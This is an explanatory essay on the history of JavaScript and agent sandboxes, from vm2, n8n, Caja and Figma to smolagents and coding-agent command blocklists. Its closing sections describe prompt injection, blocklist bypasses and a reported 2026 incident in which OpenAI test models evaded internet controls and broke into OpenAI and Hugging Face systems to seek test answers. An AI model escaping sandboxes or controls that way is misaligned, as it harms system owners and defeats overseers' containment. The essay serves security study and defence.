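Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers. The vm2 library lets a Node.js program run a guest inside its own process. The guest can use almost the whole language, because vm2 doesn't define a safe subset. Instead, vm2 gives the guest its own built-in objects and wraps every object that passes between guest and host in a JavaScript proxy, which lets vm2 intercept every operation on that object.

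vm2 therefore avoids some of the trouble that ADsafe and FBJS had with names, but it has to find every way in which an object can cross from one side to the other. In 2023 its maintainer, Patrik Simek, decided that this was no longer possible. Simek announced the end of the project after receiving a report of "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and crossed out the word "Securely!" in the project's description. The vm2 page on npm, the site from which developers download such libraries, still listed immunity to "all known methods of attacks" among its features after the package was marked as deprecated.

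Simek resumed development in late October 2025 with a change titled "Resurrection". heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* notes that Simek had blamed the growing complexity of Node.js for the decision to stop but gave no reason for starting again. A critical flaw followed in January 2026. JavaScript programs often give the engine a function to call when a slow operation finishes. vm2 filtered these functions in one version of the method that accepts them but not in an equivalent version. The repair only had to add the missing filter.

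In May 2026, maintainers and researchers disclosed about a dozen critical vm2 flaws together, according to NJIT's *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution*. Each had an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and lists which versions contain it and which fix it. Several of the flaws scored 9.8 or higher on the 0-to-10 severity scale that most advisories include.

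Some of the escapes used features recently added to the engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes one that worked only on Node.js 25 and involved WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run alongside JavaScript. OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) describes another that used `SuppressedError`, a new type of error object. A third, in an advisory that GitLab republished, used a new way for WebAssembly programs to wait for JavaScript operations to finish. vm2's wrappers could have been complete for an older engine and still have missed all three.

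The repairs also introduced new flaws. Simek had added a method to vm2 to make arrays safe as they passed between host and guest. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44008* (2026), the method could run guest code while handling the host's objects, and so give the guest access to some of them. Simek fixed the method and recorded a general rule, number eleven in a list, that vm2's internal containers must never run guest code. A later GitLab advisory covers vm2's code for formatting error reports, which broke the same rule.

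vm2 now had at least part of the map that Caja's reviewers had asked for, and it helped people to recognize the second flaw as a case of the first. But the list could not find the places where the code broke its rules. Somebody still had to look.

In another, much older flaw, vm2 passed a guest's changes to certain wrapped objects on to the host's built-in prototypes. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) gives it the maximum score of 10 and traces it to version 3.9.6. The revived project began at 3.10, so the flaw existed before Simek stopped work in 2023.

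Release 3.11.4 of vm2 closed ten advisories, according to the project's *Changelog*. The next release had to fix an earlier defense that had broken ordinary programs by making some array operations fail on read-only arrays. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* reports that, still later, the blocklist of dangerous Node.js modules was found to omit the module that starts other programs. This affected only hosts that had requested all modules or that one by name.

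The vm2 documentation now warns that "new bypasses will likely be discovered" and that vm2 should not be anyone's only defense. It describes the library as suitable for code from fairly trusted authors, such as a company's own plug-ins, and urges stronger isolation for code from strangers. Simek is still patching vm2 but no longer promises that patching will make it safe for running untrusted code, which is what a sandbox is usually for.

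### n8n from December 2025 to September 2026

n8n is a platform on which people connect applications into automatic workflows, many of which include AI models. The author of a workflow can fill in a setting with an expression, a piece of JavaScript in double curly braces that n8n evaluates on its server. An expression that escapes can run operating-system commands there. It may also obtain the stored passwords and keys for every application that n8n connects to. The attacker in the flaws below needs an account that can edit workflows.

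*Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) describes how n8n checked expressions in January 2026. n8n replaced powerful global objects with empty or reduced copies and searched the expression's text for one especially dangerous property name. It then parsed the expression into a syntax tree. One check rewrote function calls so that `this` would refer to a harmless object, another rejected property names on a blocklist, and the last restricted the dollar sign, which expressions use to refer to workflow data. An expression that passed ran in the same process as n8n itself. The design was close to that of FBJS, but the code ran on a server instead of in a web page.

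The first advisory appeared on December 19, 2025. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025), n8n sometimes evaluated expressions in a context "not sufficiently isolated from the underlying runtime". The patched versions added more safeguards around expression evaluation.

On December 21, Pillar Security reported a way past the check. JavaScript programmers can write text in quotation marks or as a template literal, which uses backticks instead, and the check did not recognize forbidden names in template literals. n8n blocked template literals two days later. Arghire reports in *Critical N8n Sandbox Escape Could Lead to Server Compromise* that Pillar got past the repair after one more day, because the check also ignored what an expression passed to a function. JSLint had similarly overlooked forbidden names in quotation marks. Pillar attributed n8n's mistakes to assumptions about how people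 would write JavaScript.

Another company, Endor Labs, found a different flaw in the same check. n8n's developers had labeled the property name as a string in TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript whose type labels are removed before the program runs. Staicu (2026), in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n*, explains that a guest could supply another kind of value. The check accepted the value because it wasn't on the blocklist, and the engine then converted it into a forbidden name. Implicit conversion had defeated ADsafe's style filter the same way in 2011, and n8n fixed the flaw as Crockford had, by testing the value's type while the program runs. n8n announced repairs for these "additional exploits" on February 4, 2026, in its *Security Advisory*.

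Meanwhile, Nehorai had found that n8n's check didn't cover `with`, an old and discouraged statement that FBJS and Caja had both rejected. Inside a `with` block, a forbidden property looked like a harmless variable in the syntax tree. Nehorai suspects that n8n's developers ignored `with` because hardly anyone still uses it.

Nehorai also broke n8n's check for the Python code that workflows can contain. Python 3.10 had given one type of error a reference to the object that caused it, and the check did not allow for this. Nehorai considers this sensitivity to changes in the language a fundamental weakness of sandboxes that inspect syntax trees. pysandbox had failed partly for a related reason, because guest code could follow an error back to the host.

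OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026) records more repairs on February 25. n8n's rewriter was supposed to redirect every undefined name in an expression to n8n's own data, much as FBJS added prefixes, but it had left `process`, the Node.js object that controls the running program, unchanged.

The company Security Joes then checked the February repair for gaps. On July 14 its researchers found that the rewriter's branch for arrow functions, a short way of writing functions, did nothing, so a name kept its ordinary meaning in some arrow functions. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this gap by comparing the code before and after the July 22 repair. The full escape also depended on a gap in the checks on property names, and the researchers remarked that "neither was covered by tests".

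Another flaw from July, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-65591*, involved computed property names, which had caused most of the trouble for the safe subsets of 2008. A later flaw was in a helper function that n8n supplies to expressions. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169*, the function looked up a name without checking that it belonged to the object, and could return a reference to one of the host's prototypes. ADsafe's `getStyle` had the same kind of gap.

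Two more advisories appeared on September 8, 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) concerns the sanitizer, the function that n8n's rewriter inserts into an expression to check property names. The engine looked up the sanitizer through `this`, and n8n had not reserved its name everywhere, so a guest could replace it with its own function, as FBJS guests once could with Facebook's `ref`.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes how guest code could replace a built-in function that it shared with n8n. Because n8n used that function when generating code for later expressions, the guest could insert its own code into whatever n8n generated next. Caja had guarded against such tampering by freezing shared objects.

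### What the advisories can't count

These advisories all record attacks that worked. Researchers don't publish the expressions that n8n correctly rejected, or the weeks they spent on vm2 without finding anything. Without a record of failed attempts, nobody can work out how likely an attack is to succeed or how much effort it takes. There are only scattered hints, such as the single day Pillar needed to defeat n8n's December repair. Pillar already knew the code by then, so that time may be a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need.

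The number of advisories also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Security Joes examined n8n because of an earlier fix, and vm2's dozen flaws came to light after the project was revived. A sandbox with no advisories may be sound, or it may be that no one has looked closely. The old flaw in vm2's handling of prototypes existed for years before anyone published an advisory about it.

The list isn't even a reliable count of flaws. n8n's February 4 advisory covers findings from both Pillar and Endor Labs, while the arrow-function flaw has two identifiers, one from July and one from August. These four projects are also well known partly because they failed, so they can't show what share of all such sandboxes fail.

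Fewer real attacks than demonstrations have been recorded. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added n8n's December flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on March 11, 2026, almost three months after a fix was available. Security Joes had seen no attacks using the arrow-function flaw when it wrote its report.

Still, the history is good evidence against inferring that a sandbox is safe because its maintainers have fixed every known escape. Each of these projects had done so several times, and each time another escape followed. The fixes usually stopped the reported attack, but they often did not correct the underlying assumption. For example, n8n blocked template literals but continued to ignore function arguments.

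n8n's record is weaker evidence about how well a careful check could do. Several of its flaws belonged to classes that researchers had described between 2008 and 2011, and a designer who knew that work might have avoided them. The vm2 escapes that used new engine features are harder to explain away. Knowledge of past attacks would not have revealed them, and the engine will go on acquiring features for as long as people develop it.

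### n8n's new engine

n8n first responded by strengthening the check. In its advisories, it suggested that administrators who could not update immediately let only fully trusted users edit workflows and limit what the server could reach, but it warned that neither step removed the risk. In the July advisory on computed names, which Corgea's *n8n* reproduces, it also suggested switching to a different expression engine, `vm`.

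This engine, which is unrelated to vm2 despite its name, runs expressions in an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. According to n8n's description of the component, it uses isolated-vm, the library Simek recommended in 2023. Marcel Laverdet, who presented FBJS in 2008, wrote isolated-vm. n8n's syntax-tree rewriter still processes the expressions, but an expression that gets past it now runs in the isolate instead of n8n's own process.

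According to n8n's *Expression engine*, `vm` is the default engine on servers from version 2.35.0, and from 1.123.73 in the older series. The company calls the previous engine "legacy", warns administrators who still use it, and plans to remove it. It says this engine runs expressions "without isolation", although the engine still checks the syntax tree. The September flaw in the shared built-in function did not affect `vm`.

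The change does not yet cover the whole product. While someone edits a workflow, the browser also evaluates expressions to show a preview, and it still uses the legacy engine by default. The flaw that let guest code replace the sanitizer also affected the editor, where one user's expression could run as JavaScript in another user's browser. n8n strongly recommends an isolated engine for the editor, available from version 2.41.0, but administrators have to turn it on.

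The new server engine has also needed a repair. According to another n8n advisory in Corgea's *n8n*, an expression could use the engine's access to array elements to reach one of the host's built-in objects and alter its prototype in the main n8n process, which let an attacker stop the service. The flaws in the old engine, by contrast, let attackers run commands on the server. n8n fixed this flaw in versions 1.123.67, 2.31.5 and 2.32.1, before it made the new engine the default.

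## What did later JavaScript sandboxes keep, and what did they give up?

Figma, which makes a browser-based design tool, took nine days in September 2019 to replace its plugin sandbox after outsiders reported ways to escape it. The old sandbox ran strangers' plugins in the same JavaScript engine as Figma's editor. The new one ran them in a second engine that shared no objects with the first, much as n8n later did with its expressions. Agoric, the company behind the old sandbox, responded to the same flaws differently. It kept host and guest code in one engine but had them share a single set of built-in objects, frozen so that neither could change them. This was possible only because JavaScript had changed since FBJS and ADsafe.

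### Strict mode

The fifth edition of the language standard, published in December 2009, introduced strict mode, which a programmer turns on by writing "use strict" at the start of a script or function. Taly and colleagues list its restrictions and explain that they are meant to make variables predictable, isolate the global object, and protect what a function keeps private. Several of the restrictions address weaknesses that had caused problems for the earlier sandboxes.

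| Rule for strict-mode code | Earlier problem |
|---|---|
| A function called on its own receives `undefined` as `this` | Library functions that returned `this` gave FBJS and ADsafe guests `window` |
| Built-in methods such as `sort` and `concat` don't return the global object | Designers had to ban or replace these methods |
| A program can't obtain a scope as an object | FBJS guests replaced Facebook's `ref` with their own function |
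| `with` is an error | A checker can't tell variables from properties inside a `with` block |
| A function can't inspect its caller | A guest could read the arguments of the trusted function that called it |

The last rule closed a leak that is easy to miss in code review. Suppose a trusted function receives a password, calls a guest's function, and compares the result with the password. The trusted function never passes the password to the guest, but in most browsers of the time, the guest's function could look up its caller and read the password from the caller's arguments.

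Strict mode also made it possible to tell from the source code which variable a name refers to. Under the third edition, a program could set `x` to 42, call a named function that returned `x`, and get 24 if other code had set a property called `x` to 24 on the prototype that all objects share. The engine searched the object that held the function's name before it reached the real variable, and that object inherited the added property. A tool that renamed or traced variables could therefore be wrong about ordinary-looking code.

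But strict mode applies to the function that contains `this`, not to the code that calls that function. A strict-mode guest could still have detached the `right` method on people.com and received `window`, unless the site had written that method in strict mode too. The guest could also still refer to `window` by name, change the built-in objects and run new code with `eval`, so a sandbox had to deal with these itself.

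### Frozen objects and the end of Caja

The fifth edition also added `Object.freeze`, which makes the engine block any change to an object's properties. Mark Miller, who had presented Caja in 2008, campaigned for it on the standards committee. *Google Caja*, a recollection by one of the project's developers, calls the function a direct result of that advocacy. Caja had needed to insert its own check wherever guest code wrote to a property, but now the browser could protect a frozen object without any inserted code.

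Google used Caja in Apps Script, its service for adding custom scripts and interfaces to its office applications. Google's *Enum SandboxMode* describes two Caja modes, one of which imitated strict mode in browsers that lacked it. In December 2014 Google added a third mode that used frames instead. In *Google Apps Script*, Gupta (2015) told developers to use only the frame mode from then on because it made interfaces faster and could do more. Google turned off the imitation mode in December 2015 and made frames the default for all scripts in July 2016. Web companies had adopted language restriction partly because frames were too limiting, but frames had become the less limiting option for Apps Script.

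Caja continued as a separate project, and new browser features kept breaking it. Reid (2017) reported in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14* that browsers had added the `import` expression and new kinds of function constructor, all of which could run code from a string. Caja's developers had not allowed for them, so a guest could escape the sandbox completely. The developers responded by parsing and rewriting every guest program to guarantee that it used only the part of the language they understood, which meant that error messages no longer pointed to useful places in the source code.

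Caja also had a flaw in how it handled HTML. Reid (2019), in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*, explains that Caja gave forbidden elements harmless new names. The browser then parsed the text inside some of them by different rules, which could turn that text into markup that Caja had not filtered.

Google archived Caja on January 31, 2021, and stopped fixing even its security flaws. It said that nobody had actively maintained Caja or kept it up to date with web security research, and that Google's own engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. It suggested that people who used Caja to sanitize HTML and CSS switch to its Closure toolkit, whose sanitizers can do that job but do not confine untrusted scripts.

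### Figma's three options

Figma wanted outside developers, many of them designers with little programming training, to be able to automate work in its editor. Its article *How to build a plugin system on the web and also sleep* describes three designs its engineers considered.

Figma's first design put each plugin in a frame that could communicate with the editor only through messages. Figma spent about a month building it and invited some testers, who had difficulty with the asynchronous code needed to send a message and wait for the reply. Each plugin also needed a copy of the document. Copying one large Microsoft file took 14 seconds, far too long for a plugin that might only swap two shapes.

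The second design ran plugins in Duktape, a small JavaScript interpreter that Figma compiled to WebAssembly to run in the browser. Plugins could then call the editor directly and get an immediate answer. Duktape had no browser functions, so a plugin could use only what Figma gave it. But Duktape ran code more slowly than the browser's own engine, and the browser's debugging tools didn't work with it.

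The third design used the Realms shim, a library that Agoric had written to imitate a proposed JavaScript feature. The shim created a hidden frame to obtain a fresh set of built-in objects, but ran the plugin alongside the editor. It placed the plugin's code inside a `with` block, which FBJS and Caja had banned because `with` changes what names mean. The shim used that effect to make the engine look up every global name in an object that the shim controlled, which returned only the names on an allowlist.

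Figma chose the shim because it let plugins run at full speed and let developers use the normal debugger. Its engineers thought the shim was small enough to audit, and Agoric had already reviewed its security once, in 2018. They also knew that the editor could easily undermine the shim by giving a plugin one of the editor's own functions, because the plugin could follow that function's prototype back to the editor's built-in objects.

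To avoid checking every new editor function for this mistake, Figma wrote an interface of about 500 lines and built all its other interfaces on top of it. This interface treated the sandbox as if it were a separate engine. The editor could copy numbers and strings in and out, but it could refer to a plugin's objects only through handles, which identified the objects without exposing them directly. Figma also recognized that the shim might have an undiscovered flaw, in which case the interface meant it could switch to a real interpreter without breaking existing plugins.

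A plugin that needed its own window or network access ran that part in an ordinary frame, which exchanged messages with the part that edited the document.

### The escapes of September 2019

An outside contributor known as XmiliaH posted the first escape publicly on September 14, and Agoric fixed it the same day. Outsiders reported three more privately over the next eight days. Warner (2019) explains in *Realms-shim Security Updates* that all four allowed a complete escape.

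The first flaw was in how the shim started a guest program. It had to make the browser's unrestricted `eval` available for a moment and then withdraw it, but an error at the wrong time could leave it available. The other three flaws exposed objects from the host's set of built-ins. In one, the shim sometimes rejected code by throwing an error object that came from the host, and the object's prototypes led back to the host's built-ins. Agoric had a function that replaced such errors with safe copies, and began using it in more places. XmiliaH then found that this function relied on an array feature that guests could change.

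Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) describes the company's response. Figma stopped approving new plugins on the day of the first report. It deployed Agoric's repair three days later, then blocked updates to existing plugins, because an update reached every user immediately. On September 25 it replaced the shim with QuickJS, another small JavaScript engine, compiled to WebAssembly. Figma examined the published plugins and found no evidence that any had used the flaws. It had always reviewed new plugins by hand, but only for quality, since reviewers can overlook an attack.

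In October, XmiliaH found more flaws, some of which resembled those in ADsafe's library. The shim assumed that a value from the guest was a string or an array, and called its methods, which the guest could have written. Warner (2019), in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, traces one flaw to two changes that were each safe alone. Agoric had moved its check for dangerous source code into a general list of steps, and later changed how it assembled that list. Together, the changes let a guest remove the check.

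Agoric concluded that built-in objects that programs can change are "really hard to secure", especially when there are two sets of them. Warner reviewed eleven flaws in the shim and judged that eight would have been harmless if host and guest had shared a single frozen set of built-ins. The other three were the problem with `eval`, a bug in Microsoft Edge, and the removable check. Agoric was assessing a design it already preferred, and the review covered only known flaws in the old one. But the reasoning is easy to follow for each of the eight. A guest that obtains a host array gains nothing if it already has the same array functions and can't alter them.

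Agoric stopped maintaining the Realms shim that month and moved Secure ECMAScript, the sandbox it had built on the shim, to the new design.

### Hardened JavaScript

Developers now call this design Hardened JavaScript. In its main implementation, documented in Endo's *SES*, the host first calls `lockdown`, which freezes the built-in objects and everything reachable from them. The host then creates a compartment, which has its own global object, and runs the guest there. The compartment contains the ordinary tools of the language but no access to the network, page or files. The guest gets anything else only if the host adds it to the compartment, much as a Caja host supplied it through the imports object.

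This removes the problem with `obj[name]` that the 2008 systems had to solve at run time. If `name` holds "constructor", a guest may still reach a built-in constructor, but it is frozen. If the lookup would lead to `Function`, which turns strings into code, the guest gets a dummy that only throws errors. Each compartment has its own working `Function`, but the code it creates can access only that compartment's globals. The host therefore needs no list of dangerous property names, and the guest can use square brackets at full speed.

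A host still has to be careful about what it gives a guest. Van Cutsem's *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications* uses the example of a shared log that one guest may only write to and another may only read. `Object.freeze` protects the log object but not the functions attached to it, so Hardened JavaScript provides `harden`, which freezes those too. Even then, if the reading function returns the original list of messages, the guest that calls it can empty the list. The programmer has to return a copy and give each guest only the function it needs.

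Endo claims that a guest starts with access to only one object it can change, its own global object, and that it can't measure time or communicate with the outside. It does not claim to stop a guest from running forever or using up memory. These claims assume that every script that ran before `lockdown` is trustworthy. Confining an advertisement on a publisher's page would therefore still depend on the publisher's earlier scripts, but scripts that ran after `lockdown` could not add methods to all strings.

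Most existing libraries work under these rules. Libraries that change built-in objects break, and some others fail when they set a property whose name also exists on a frozen prototype.

Freezing objects also can't remove syntax. The expression `import(...)` loads another program, and the host can't withhold it because `import` is a keyword, not an object. Hardened JavaScript therefore searches the guest's source text for it. OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) records that the search missed one legal way of writing the expression. Guests could use it to reach the host's module loader and, depending on the host, leak data or run any code. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The patch, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, extended the search pattern to cover the missing case.

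The same search rejects some harmless programs. Socket's *@endo/evasive-transform* describes a tool that rewrites comments because Hardened JavaScript would refuse a program with a comment that looks like an `import` expression. Vieitez Parra (2023) proposed a cleverer text replacement in *Censoring mechanism for import using escape sequences*, but another developer replied that no such method could reliably tell code from comments and strings without parsing the program. Caja had switched to parsing in 2017 for a closely related reason.

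Two engineering reviews in 2021 found no critical flaws in the code. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* lists one flaw in each of 2022, 2023 and 2025. The last, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025), exposed some of a host page's top-level variables to guest code. Those variables are not properties of the page's global object, so giving the guest code a different global object did not hide them.

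The project is still active in 2026. Snyk's *ses vulnerabilities* lists six maintainers, recent changes and no known flaws in the package. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and Agoric use it to limit what plug-ins, contracts or third-party libraries can do. But it is still an add-on to the language. Compartments were only at the first stage of the standards process in late 2022, and according to the Hardened JavaScript site, the project's two implementations still differ.

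Libraries that leave the host's built-ins changeable still have the older problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25881* (2026), guest code in SandboxJS could alter the host's prototypes because the library lost track of which objects it had marked as protected.

### A second engine

In Figma's new design, the plugin's objects exist only inside QuickJS. To the browser, they are numbers in a WebAssembly program's memory. The editor can't accidentally give a plugin one of its own objects, because QuickJS couldn't use it. To pass a point with the coordinates 10 and 10, the editor creates a new object inside QuickJS and copies the two numbers into it.

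Most of the earlier escapes followed a reference from the guest's objects to the host's, and Figma's QuickJS sandbox has no such references. If a plugin detaches a method and calls it, `this` can at most be the global object inside QuickJS. An object's prototypes and constructors also belong to QuickJS. Figma says its engineers can no longer confuse an object from one side with an object from the other "because the object representations are too different".

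Copying also helps with values that change after a check. When the editor's code reads a string, it receives plain text that the plugin can't alter. Checking and then using that same copy avoids the flaw in ADsafe's style filter. A carelessly written wrapper that reads the value twice could still have the same flaw.

The main drawback is speed. The browser's engine compiles frequently run code into fast machine instructions, while a small interpreter executes the program step by step. Figma found that some plugins ran somewhat slower. It also lost the use of the browser's built-in debugger for plugin code, which had been one of its main reasons for choosing the shim. Figma still kept QuickJS after Agoric had repaired the shim, because it considered the separate engine "intrinsically more secure" and switching back would have disrupted developers again.

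A plugin still has to call the editor's functions to do anything useful, and those functions can still have flaws. For example, a function might take a property name from the plugin and look it up on an editor object without checking it. The plugin could then read or change something it shouldn't, even though it never gets a reference to the object, as with ADsafe's `getStyle`. n8n's new engine had the same kind of flaw.

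QuickJS is also a large C program, and C programs can corrupt their own memory. WebAssembly confines that damage to the memory assigned to QuickJS. A plugin that took control of the interpreter could still call every function Figma had given the interpreter, with any values, so those functions shouldn't rely on QuickJS to behave correctly.

No engine can prevent a plugin from misusing access it is supposed to have. A Figma plugin can read the document and send messages to its own frame, which can reach the network, so it could send a confidential design to a stranger without escaping the sandbox. Figma lets its business customers' administrators restrict staff to approved plugins. Google's bounty team had made a similar point about AngularJS.

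### Isolates, processes, containers and virtual machines

Someone who wants to run JavaScript written by an AI model can choose among the same boundaries. In *JavaScript Sandboxing Research*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether Node.js worker threads could serve as a sandbox. Its answer compared worker threads with isolated-vm, vm2, two versions of QuickJS and the workers in Deno, another system for running JavaScript on servers. An operator can also put the whole JavaScript system behind a boundary that the operating system or the processor enforces.

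| Boundary | What the guest has to itself | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Compartment | Global object | Frozen built-ins, engine, process |
| Isolate | All JavaScript objects and the memory that holds them | Engine code, process |
| Process | Memory that the operating system protects | Operating system, and any files or network its permissions allow |
| Container | Its own view of files, network and running programs | Operating-system kernel |
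| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and simulated hardware | Physical machine and the software that divides it up |

An isolate uses the same fast engine as the host, so it avoids the slowness of a small interpreter. But it also runs in the host's process, where a memory error in the engine could expose the host's data. The guest may also be able to infer secrets by timing operations. Endo's advice for compartments is to run any guest that needs a precise clock alone in its own process.

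The operating system keeps one process from reading another's memory, even if the guest takes over its JavaScript engine. But a process ordinarily starts with the permissions of the user who launched it, so a script in a separate process may be able to delete that user's files unless the operator removes those permissions first.

A container combines such restrictions. The programs inside have their own set of files and, if the operator chooses, no network access. They still share a kernel with every other program on the machine, and a flaw in that kernel can let them escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must also break through the software that separates one machine from another. Small virtual machines omit most of the simulated hardware, so they start faster and have less code to attack.

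An operator could also nest these boundaries by putting n8n's whole server, isolates included, in a container or virtual machine. The outer boundaries don't depend on recognizing dangerous JavaScript, so a new language feature is less likely to weaken them than it was to weaken Caja.

Later sandboxes also control less of what code does through permitted connections. A model-written script that corrects addresses in a customer database needs access to that database, and it can use that access to delete records whether it runs in an isolate or a virtual machine. The operator can prevent this by giving the script a wrapper that only changes addresses, but must write the wrapper as carefully as Crockford had to write ADsafe's.

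## What changes when a capable model writes the code?

Tools that let AI models run code now also use checks like n8n's to protect the computer. smolagents, a Python library for building AI agents, checks every program its agents run on the user's own machine. Programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex check commands against lists of rules before running them. A model writes the guest code in these tools, whereas in 2008 an advertiser or a small developer wrote it. The model may write hundreds of programs in a day, and it reads the error message whenever the host rejects one.

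### An interpreter for model-written Python

An AI agent is a model that calls tools, such as a web search, in a loop until it finishes a task. Most agents request a tool by writing its name and arguments in a fixed data format. In smolagents, which the AI company Hugging Face publishes, the model instead writes a short Python program that calls the tools as functions. One program can run a search for each item in a list, so the agent needs fewer steps. Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, reports a 30% reduction.

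smolagents does not pass these programs to ordinary Python by default. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes a special interpreter that parses each program into a syntax tree and carries it out one operation at a time. If a program uses an operation that the interpreter's developers haven't defined, it stops with an error. It also stops if the program imports a package that isn't on an allowlist. The standard list has eleven packages, for jobs such as arithmetic, dates, random numbers and text matching. An endless loop ends after a million rounds.

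A permitted package can hold a reference to a forbidden one, just as a harmless JavaScript object could lead back to `window`. The interpreter therefore also checks for forbidden packages as the program runs. Hugging Face later made it inspect every value that an operation returns, letting numbers, strings and lists through but blocking dangerous functions. Because so much of the checking happens at run time, the design is closer to Caja than to ADsafe.

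Users can add packages to the allowlist, but NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* advises against it. The security consultancy recommends that generated Python do only logic, mathematics, text handling and tool calls. If an agent needs database access, the developer should write a tool for it and build the limits into the tool.

Hugging Face's warnings about the interpreter have become stronger. An early version of its documentation called the interpreter "a first layer of security" that was "certainly not watertight". By May 2026, Roucher's description of the library warned that the interpreter "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". Hugging Face's reference manual, *Python code executors*, tells users to run untrusted code in a separate, remote environment instead. Advisories record several escapes. For example, NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes one through permitted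 modules and functions, and NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* attributes another to an incomplete fix.

### Lists of forbidden commands

Claude Code and Codex control a computer mainly through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. They check each command against a blocklist and an allowlist, and ask the user or, in some products, a second model to approve any command on neither list. Users approve 93% of these requests, so *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) argues that the blocklist provides most of the protection.

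A blocklist rule matches the wording of a command, but the harm depends on what the command does. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 blocklists from public software projects and inferred which file operations each list was meant to prevent. They then had a language model propose other commands with the same effect and tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists let through something they were meant to block. Even the list built into Claude Code's automatic mode omitted a standard utility that can run arbitrary code.

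The researchers had to infer what each list was for, and some authors had deliberately left out commands with many harmless uses. Those gaps still let through operations the lists were meant to block. Completing a list aimed at specific operations would take 217 more commands on average.

### A mistake, a planted instruction, or an aim of the model's own

What a syntax check is worth depends on why the code is harmful.

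The model may simply have made a mistake. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, two of which measured how often agents go wrong without an attacker. In one, removing the sentence that told Claude Code what it was authorized to do raised its rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. In the other, the best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure on only 23.8% of programming tasks.

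A syntax check is quite good at stopping a mistake that needs a forbidden feature. If a confused model tries to import a package that can delete files, smolagents blocks the import, and the model usually has to find another way to do the task. The check can work despite having gaps, because a mistaken program is unlikely to hit one by chance. Hugging Face reported using the interpreter for a variety of purposes without ever observing damage, which is reasonable evidence about mistakes but little evidence about attacks.

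The check doesn't catch mistakes made with permitted features, such as a refund to the wrong customer. In Rashidi's first example, the agents had permission for all the unrequested actions they took.

Harmful code can also come from an instruction planted in something the model read. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page in the same form, and Rashidi identifies this lack of separation as a root cause of many attacks. Someone who controls the page can include an instruction and hope the model obeys it, which is called prompt injection. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes a smolagents escape in which the attacker has to trick the agent this way into writing the hostile program.

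In this case the host again faces the attacker of 2008, who now gets the model to reproduce a program written in advance. Chen and Lin assume that this attacker knows every rule, because projects often keep their rule lists alongside their source code. The check will stop an attacker who hasn't read the list, but it can't identify where the code came from. It also won't stop an instruction to send a confidential file with the agent's ordinary email tool.

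Rules about actions can be more effective here than rules about syntax. One system in Rashidi's survey checks each tool call just before it runs, and a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. However, its developers designed the attacks themselves, as did the developers of every other isolation or access-control system in the survey.

Finally, a model may act toward a result that nobody requested, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI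 says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had become "hyperfocused" on the exercise.

People had set the goal of passing the test, but no one had told the agents to break in. The break-ins didn't improve the scores. The agents kept going partly to satisfy a scoring rule they had read about online, which OpenAI's version of the test did not use. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some earlier probing of this kind, which may have made the behavior more likely.

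The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was a research model it did not plan to release. OpenAI still expects such incidents to become more common as models improve. Hugging Face had described a related danger in its documentation, a model that somebody has tampered with, and rated it extremely unlikely with well-known models on secure systems. The July incident involved OpenAI's own models, which nobody had tampered with.

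A syntax check would have had little to detect in July, because the agents first reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had left open to them for installing software. A check on a program's form can't distinguish a hostile request to a permitted service from an ordinary one unless the two are written differently. If a check does block a model this persistent, the model can look for gaps in it without anyone planning the attack.

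### The model compared with an attacker of 2008

Breaking FBJS required people who knew obscure parts of the JavaScript standard and were willing to test them in five browsers. Much of what they learned is now in public papers, advisories and repair notes, and models learn from public text. ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises based on real flaws in widely used software, gives some idea of how well models can use such knowledge. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from a May 2026 paper in which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 exercises (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Most of the other models solved fewer than 15, so turning a published flaw into an attack was still difficult for most models in the spring of 2026.

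Being told about a flaw helps some models more than others. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models tried to escape containers with known flaws planted in them. When told which flaw a container had, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on the hard tasks. GPT-5 gained a lot early in its attempts but finished with about the same success as without the hint.

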